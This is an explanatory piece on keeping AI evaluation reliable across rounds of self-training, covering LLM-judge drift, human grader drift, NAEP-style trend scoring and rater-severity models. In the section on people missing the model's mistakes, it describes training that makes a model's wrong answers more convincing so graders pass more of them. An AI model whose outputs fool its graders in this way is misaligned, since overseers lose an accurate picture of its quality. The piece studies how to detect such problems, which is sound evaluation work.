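### A fixed judge on changing cases

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call it "judge drift" when a fixed judge comes to agree less with people because the cases it grades have changed. They tested ways to correct it by rewriting the judge's prompt. Two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4, scored conversations between shoppers and chatbots on a scale of 1 to 5. The conversations came in streams of 500 items, and in each stream the mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214.

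Prompts rewritten before the change lost much of their advantage afterwards. In one set of streams, GPT-5.4-nano's typical error with one rewriting method was 58% smaller than with the original prompt before the change, but 12% larger than with the original prompt just after it. Later rewriting restored part of the gain. A prompt adjusted to fit recent human grades can therefore become too specialised, which is another reason not to keep tuning a judge between rounds.

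Kleinkop and colleagues also compared rewriting on a fixed timetable with using a trigger that started a rewrite when the average error over the last 20 or 50 items exceeded a limit. The most sensitive trigger lowered the overall error from 0.59 to 0.49 points with one rewriting method and from 0.53 to 0.47 with another. In seven of eight tests, the trigger did at least as well as the timetable.

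This result doesn't show that a trigger can replace regular human grading. The trigger had a human score for every item immediately, so it saved no human work. The most sensitive version got its lower error by rewriting the prompt more often. The test also covered only sudden changes on one dataset, with three streams per condition.

### Slow changes that triggers miss

Suppose the judge and the data sources stay the same while the true pass rate falls by 1 point per round and the judge's bias grows by 1 point. People would pass 80% of responses in round 1 and 73% in round 8, but the judge would pass 82% in every round. The anchor pairs would also look normal because the judge hasn't changed. A developer who asked for human grading only after a surprising score, a new judge or a new data source would never ask for it.

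A trigger based on agreement with people isn't sensitive enough either. In the example with 500 prompts, the bias grew by 5 points between rounds 1 and 2, but agreement fell only from 90% to 85.8%. With 150 human grades, the margin of error on the 85.8% alone is almost 5 points.

Regular human grading can detect slow growth in bias if the developer compares each result with round 1, not just with the previous round. With 150 separately sampled responses in each round, the margin of error on a change in bias is about 6.5 points. If people graded every round, growth of 1 point per round would typically become clear in round 8. Grading only every third round (1, 4, 7 and 10) would take a third of the hours, and the growth would typically become clear in round 10.

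Fitting a straight line through the estimates from all graded rounds makes better use of small samples. If people graded a new random sample of 50 responses in each of 12 rounds, the line's slope would estimate steady growth in bias to within about 0.8 points per round. This would be precise enough to detect growth of 1 point per round, but only near the end of the programme.

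## Are human grades a stable standard?

Human grades from different rounds are comparable only if graders apply the same standard in every round. But grades can shift even on identical responses, because graders leave, instructions change, and people revise their criteria as they read. Developers can measure this shift by having the current graders regrade earlier responses, as large school-testing programmes do.

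### Why people's grades move

The simplest reason for human grades to shift between rounds is a change of graders. Suppose half of the round 1 graders are lenient and would pass 90% of a set of responses, while the other half are strict and would pass 60%, for an average of 75%. If only 30% of the round 2 graders are lenient, the average on the same responses falls to 69%, even though no individual grader has become stricter.

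Scoring procedures also affect how much scorers agree. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a set of tests that the US government gives to samples of students. In 2002, its scorers commonly discussed difficult writing answers in pairs or groups, but in 2007 each scorer worked alone. According to NCES, the government statistics agency responsible for NAEP, changes like this are the main reason agreement between scorers differed significantly between the two years.

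People also change their criteria because of what they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) first described this in evaluations of language models and called it criteria drift. In the study, nine developers built automatic checks for a model that listed the well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. The developers graded some of its outputs as good or bad, and five changed their criteria while grading. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of fault. Two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns. One of these two also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

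The sessions gave developers at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs. In self-training the outputs change every round, so graders could encounter an unfamiliar kind of fault at any point.

Fatigue is another possible cause, though the study did not measure it. Three of the nine developers found it difficult to keep all the criteria in mind at once, and this may well get harder after several hours of grading. If graders always reach the new responses last, a drop in their concentration will look like a change in the model.

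Graders may also change their minds for good reasons. A programme that runs for a year could span an election or a new immigration law, and afterwards the same careful graders might grade the same response differently.

### When a stricter panel looks like a worse model

In the example with 500 prompts, people passed 80% of the round 1 responses and 74% of the round 2 responses. So far, the example has assumed that the human standard stayed the same. Suppose the round 2 panel also re-marks the round 1 responses.

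| | Round 1 panel | Round 2 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 responses | 80% | 75% |
| Round 2 responses | Not graded | 74% |

The apparent fall of 6 points now has two parts:

74 − 80 = (74 − 75) + (75 − 80) = −1 − 5

The responses became worse by 1 point by the current panel's standard, and the other 5 points come from stricter grading.

The stricter panel also distorts the estimate of judge bias. The pinned judge passed 82% of the responses in round 1 and 81% in round 2, so its bias seemed to grow from +2 to +7 points. If the new panel is 5 points stricter on the round 2 responses too, the original panel would have passed 79% of them, and the judge's bias relative to that panel would still be +2. Without the re-marking, a developer would wrongly attribute the increase to the judge instead of the change in graders.

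### Trend scoring in school tests

NAEP has the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2022, 128 scorers marked about two million written answers in mathematics alone, and the results had to be comparable with those of earlier years. The usual check is trend scoring, in which scorers rescore a set of responses from an earlier occasion (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*).

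NCES checks scoring consistency between assessment years separately from consistency within a year. For the within-year check, a second scorer marks about 1,000 answers per question in large assessments and about 500 in smaller ones. For the check between years, called trend scoring, current scorers mark answers from the previous assessment, and NCES compares the new scores with the old. The sample for the 2020 reading test of nine-year-olds was 1,000 answers per question from 2012, according to NCES's *Score range, Cohen's Kappa, and intraclass correlation for the constructed-response items*.

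The thresholds depend on the number of possible scores for a question. For questions with two or three possible scores, NCES wants the agreement between old and new scores to be within 8 percent of the agreement between scorers in the earlier assessment, and Cohen's kappa to be above 0.7. For questions with four to six possible scores, the limits are 10 percent and 0.6. Results outside these limits lead to an investigation.

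Graders can become stricter without agreement rates showing it. Suppose current graders re-mark 100 old responses, changing 8 from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. The pass rate drops by 5 points, but the new grades still agree with the old ones on 89 responses. If two round 1 graders typically agreed on 90%, this would look normal, and kappa would be 0.69 for both comparisons.

A test of the average change is more sensitive to this. NCES's *t statistics*, a page last updated in 2009, gives the formula

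t = average change in score / (standard deviation of the changes / √number of responses)

Scorers had to stop work if t fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. They resumed only after the trainer and supervisor agreed on a remedy, usually retraining or a discussion of sample answers. In the example t is −1.52, so the graders would have to stop, although this value would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level.

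The drawback is a higher false-alarm rate, about 15% by NCES's estimate when samples are large. Over 12 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 86%. This is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a discussion among the graders, but a developer shouldn't treat an alarm as proof that the standard has moved.

An average across questions can hide a problem with a single question. In the 2019 results of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, Canadian scorers matched the earlier scores on fourth-grade mathematics 95% of the time on average, but only 76% of the time on one question. A developer should therefore check each topic in the frozen set separately, since graders may have changed their standard on abortion but not on immigration.

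Some changes are too large for this kind of check. NCES published no cross-year agreement figures for its 2008 arts test because the scoring procedures had changed. It also published none for its 2011 writing test, which started a new scale and was the first that students took on computers.

### Mixing old responses among new ones

Developers can adapt trend scoring to self-training as follows.

1. Save the round 1 grading guidelines, along with graded examples and any rulings on doubtful cases.
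2. Before each round of grading, have the graders practise on responses that earlier graders have already marked.
3. Shuffle stored round 1 responses among the new ones, and hide the model version, the earlier grade and the judge's score.
4. Compare the old and new grades for the stored responses partway through, so that there is still time to retrain the graders.
5. Estimate the model's progress from the current graders' marks on both sets of responses.

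Shuffling spreads the effects of fatigue over both old and new responses. It also hides which responses are new, so that graders don't judge those more strictly. Graders may still be able to tell, because a model's style can change so much that they recognise its later responses. Those who took part in round 1 may also remember the old ones.

Donoghue and Sgammato mention selecting old responses for regrading either in equal numbers from each score category or in proportion to the original scores. Selecting equal numbers can make the grading standard appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose the round 1 graders passed 800 of 1,000 responses, and an equally strict new panel would change 60 borderline passes to fails and 60 borderline fails to passes. In a sample of 100 passes and 100 fails, about 7 or 8 passes would become fails, but 30 fails would become passes. The new panel would seem about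 11 percentage points more lenient.

Weighting the passes by 80% and the fails by 20% removes this error. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) confirms that reweighting corrects the expected values of agreement and t, but warns that the usual significance limits may still not apply. A simple random sample avoids this problem.

The sample also has to be large enough to measure a shift in the panel's standard. The table shows the 95% margin of error on that shift if 8% of old grades switch from pass to fail and 3% switch from fail to pass.

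| Old responses re-marked | Margin on the shift |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 150 | 5.2 points |
| 300 | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points |

With 150 old responses, a shift of 4 points could easily go unnoticed, so keeping the original grades as the baseline because a test found no shift is risky. The comparison in step 5 is safer because it doesn't use the old grades. If the current panel grades both rounds' responses to the same 150 prompts, any strictness that applies equally to both cancels out. This doubles the grading, so a developer might do it only every few rounds and before important decisions.

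The same approach works when graders discover a new kind of fault. The developer can add the fault to the guidelines, give them a new version number, and have people grade both old and new responses under the new version. If graders apply the new criterion only to new responses, the model will seem to have developed a fault that it may have had from the start.

### Adjusting for severe graders

Statistical models can adjust a grade for the strictness of the person who gave it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a many-facet Rasch model, a common tool in educational testing. For pass/fail grades, it simplifies to

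log(chance of pass / chance of fail) = quality of response − difficulty of criterion − severity of grader

Suppose an average grader, with a severity of 0, would pass 80% of responses of a certain quality, or four for every one failed. A grader with a severity of 0.29 would pass 75%, or three for every one failed. On responses that the average grader passes half the time, the more severe grader would pass 43%. The same severity thus lowers the pass rate by 5 points in one case and 7 in the other, so adding the same number of points to both rates would not correct for it.

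The full model also handles longer scales, where some graders avoid the highest and lowest scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four criteria. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received scores from raters who were unusually severe and stayed near the middle of the scale.

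This ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept. A simpler model without any terms for the raters also changed the order, so rater severity doesn't explain the whole difference. They also could not estimate a joint model, so they fit the model separately for each source. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, which makes comparisons between sources uncertain.

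The adjustment can't replace re-marking old responses. If one panel grades only round 1 and another grades only round 2, lower grades in round 2 could mean that the second panel is more severe or that the second model is worse. The statistical model can't tell these apart unless the panels share some graders or responses. Having the second panel also grade old responses that the first panel graded provides this overlap.

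Judge models can be included in the same analysis as extra graders. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this in *Rating the Raters* with nine language models that labelled hate speech, and found that the models differed from people in severity and in sensitivity to the group targeted. A single severity figure per judge would therefore be too simple. Developers should also check how well these statistical models fit their data, because Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI test data often differ from the human test results that item response theory was designed for.

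### How far people agree with each other

Disagreement between people limits how closely any judge can match them. Yang and colleagues used kappa to compare the best judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

| Dataset | Best judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (choosing the better of two answers) | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers graded on three levels) | 0.620 | 0.562 |

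On PandaLM, people agreed with each other much more than the judge agreed with them, so human grades contained consistent information that the judge missed. On Judge's Verdict, the judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. The Judge's Verdict sample had only 200 answers, so this small difference could be due to chance.

A judge model can agree with human graders more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each grade 90% of responses correctly and make their mistakes independently. They would agree with each other on 82% of the responses, while a judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 90%. But a judge could also agree with the graders often because it had learned their shared biases. Comparing these agreement rates therefore can't show whether a judge is good enough to replace people.

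When human agreement is low, as on a task like Judge's Verdict, the developer should find out why people disagree before adding more graders. A larger panel would make the average grade more precise, but the grades may not all measure the same thing.

### When people miss the model's mistakes

The argument that a model can outgrow its judge also applies to human graders. Dorner and colleagues' bound on bias, which compares a judge model with human graders, still holds when human graders are compared with the correct answers. Graders who are right 90% of the time could overstate or understate a model's accuracy by 10 points.

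Training could lead human graders to pass more wrong answers. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct in both rounds, and graders pass all of them. In round 1 they also pass 10% of the wrong answers, which gives a pass rate of 82%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and graders pass 40% of them, the pass rate rises to 88%. Regrading the round 1 answers would not reveal this problem, because graders would still pass only 10% of the wrong ones.

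This danger is plausible, since Shankar and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to trust AI systems too much. Its size depends on the task. *EuroExec*, a benchmark of business decisions, offers some recent evidence that experts can still recognise work that is better than a leading model's. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 professionals grade long answers from six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, without knowing which model wrote them. For 33 of the 413 questions, the person who wrote the question also wrote an answer, and other experts ranked that answer first 74% of the time.

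The comparison favoured the human answers because the people who wrote them also wrote the checklists for grading them. They also revised each question or its checklist until a smaller model met no more than 60% of the checklist on average. A preference for expert answers also doesn't show that the experts noticed every fault in the models' answers.

Experts also disagree. When Arnal and colleagues compared the rankings of two experts who had graded the same answers, the rank correlation was only 0.34 for overall preference. It was 0.43 when they derived the rankings from the checklists, so listing specific requirements made the grading somewhat more consistent.

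Giving graders more time should help them find subtle errors, but it raises the cost of each grade. For factual questions, reference answers and source documents are probably a better use of the money, since they let graders check claims without already knowing the answers. Graders, like a judge model, should have these aids from round 1.

A second model could help graders by listing possible faults for them to verify, but it may miss the same faults as the judge. If the assisted graders then miss them too, comparing their grades with the judge's will not reveal the judge's bias. A developer can limit this risk by choosing an assistant unrelated to the judge and having people grade part of the sample without it.

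Developers can also test their graders by inserting a serious error into each of 20 otherwise good responses, mixing these in with the rest, and counting how many the graders catch. If graders catch 18 of the 20, they are probably reading carefully, though planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own.

### Mistakes and differences in values

On questions about values, graders can disagree without either of them being wrong. The right response depends on the source of the disagreement.

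| Why two grades differ | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One grader missed an error | A response gives the wrong year for an abortion law | Check a source and correct the grade |
| The guidelines are unclear | Graders differ on whether a balanced response may end with a recommendation | Clarify the rule and re-mark the affected responses |
| The graders hold different values | Graders differ on how much weight an immigration response should give to national identity | Keep both grades and report the split |

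The developer can ask graders separate questions about factual accuracy, compliance with the guidelines, and whether they find the response acceptable. A single overall grade mixes the three, so if the pass rate falls by 6 points, nobody can tell whether the model made more errors or graders disliked its positions.

A majority vote can exaggerate small changes in opinion. If three of five graders accept a response in one round and only two accept it in the next, the majority verdict flips even though only one grader changed sides. Reporting the share who accept it, 60% and then 40%, is more informative.

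A grader who objects to every response that takes a side will look severe, so a severity adjustment will partly cancel that objection. This makes sense if the grader is misapplying the guidelines, but not if the grader is expressing a view that the panel was meant to represent. For value questions, it is usually better to keep the mix of graders the same in each round, or to weight their grades to a fixed mix.

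### The original standard or the current one?

If people's values change during a long programme, the developer has to decide whose standard to use. In this invented example, the model and the public have both changed by round 10.

| | Round 1 standard | Current standard |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 responses | 80% | 72% |
| Round 10 responses | 74% | 79% |

The model got 6 points worse by the original standard and 7 points better by the current one. A developer who compared the original grades from round 1 (80%) with the current grades from round 10 (79%) would conclude that the model had barely changed.

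The current standard is more relevant to deciding whether to release the model, because today's users will read the responses. The original standard is better for testing whether self-training preserved the values the developer wanted to keep, but it is harder to apply later. New graders can learn the round 1 guidelines and practise on graded examples, which works reasonably well for explicit rules. However, they can't fully set aside their own opinions when they have to judge what is fair or acceptable.

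Relying on the current standard alone is also risky, because graders who have read thousands of a model's responses may get used to its habits and stop objecting to them. To check for this, the developer can have new graders who have not seen the model's responses grade some of the same ones. If the experienced graders are consistently more lenient, the new graders' written reasons may show whether the experienced graders have learned to apply the guidelines better or have stopped noticing faults.
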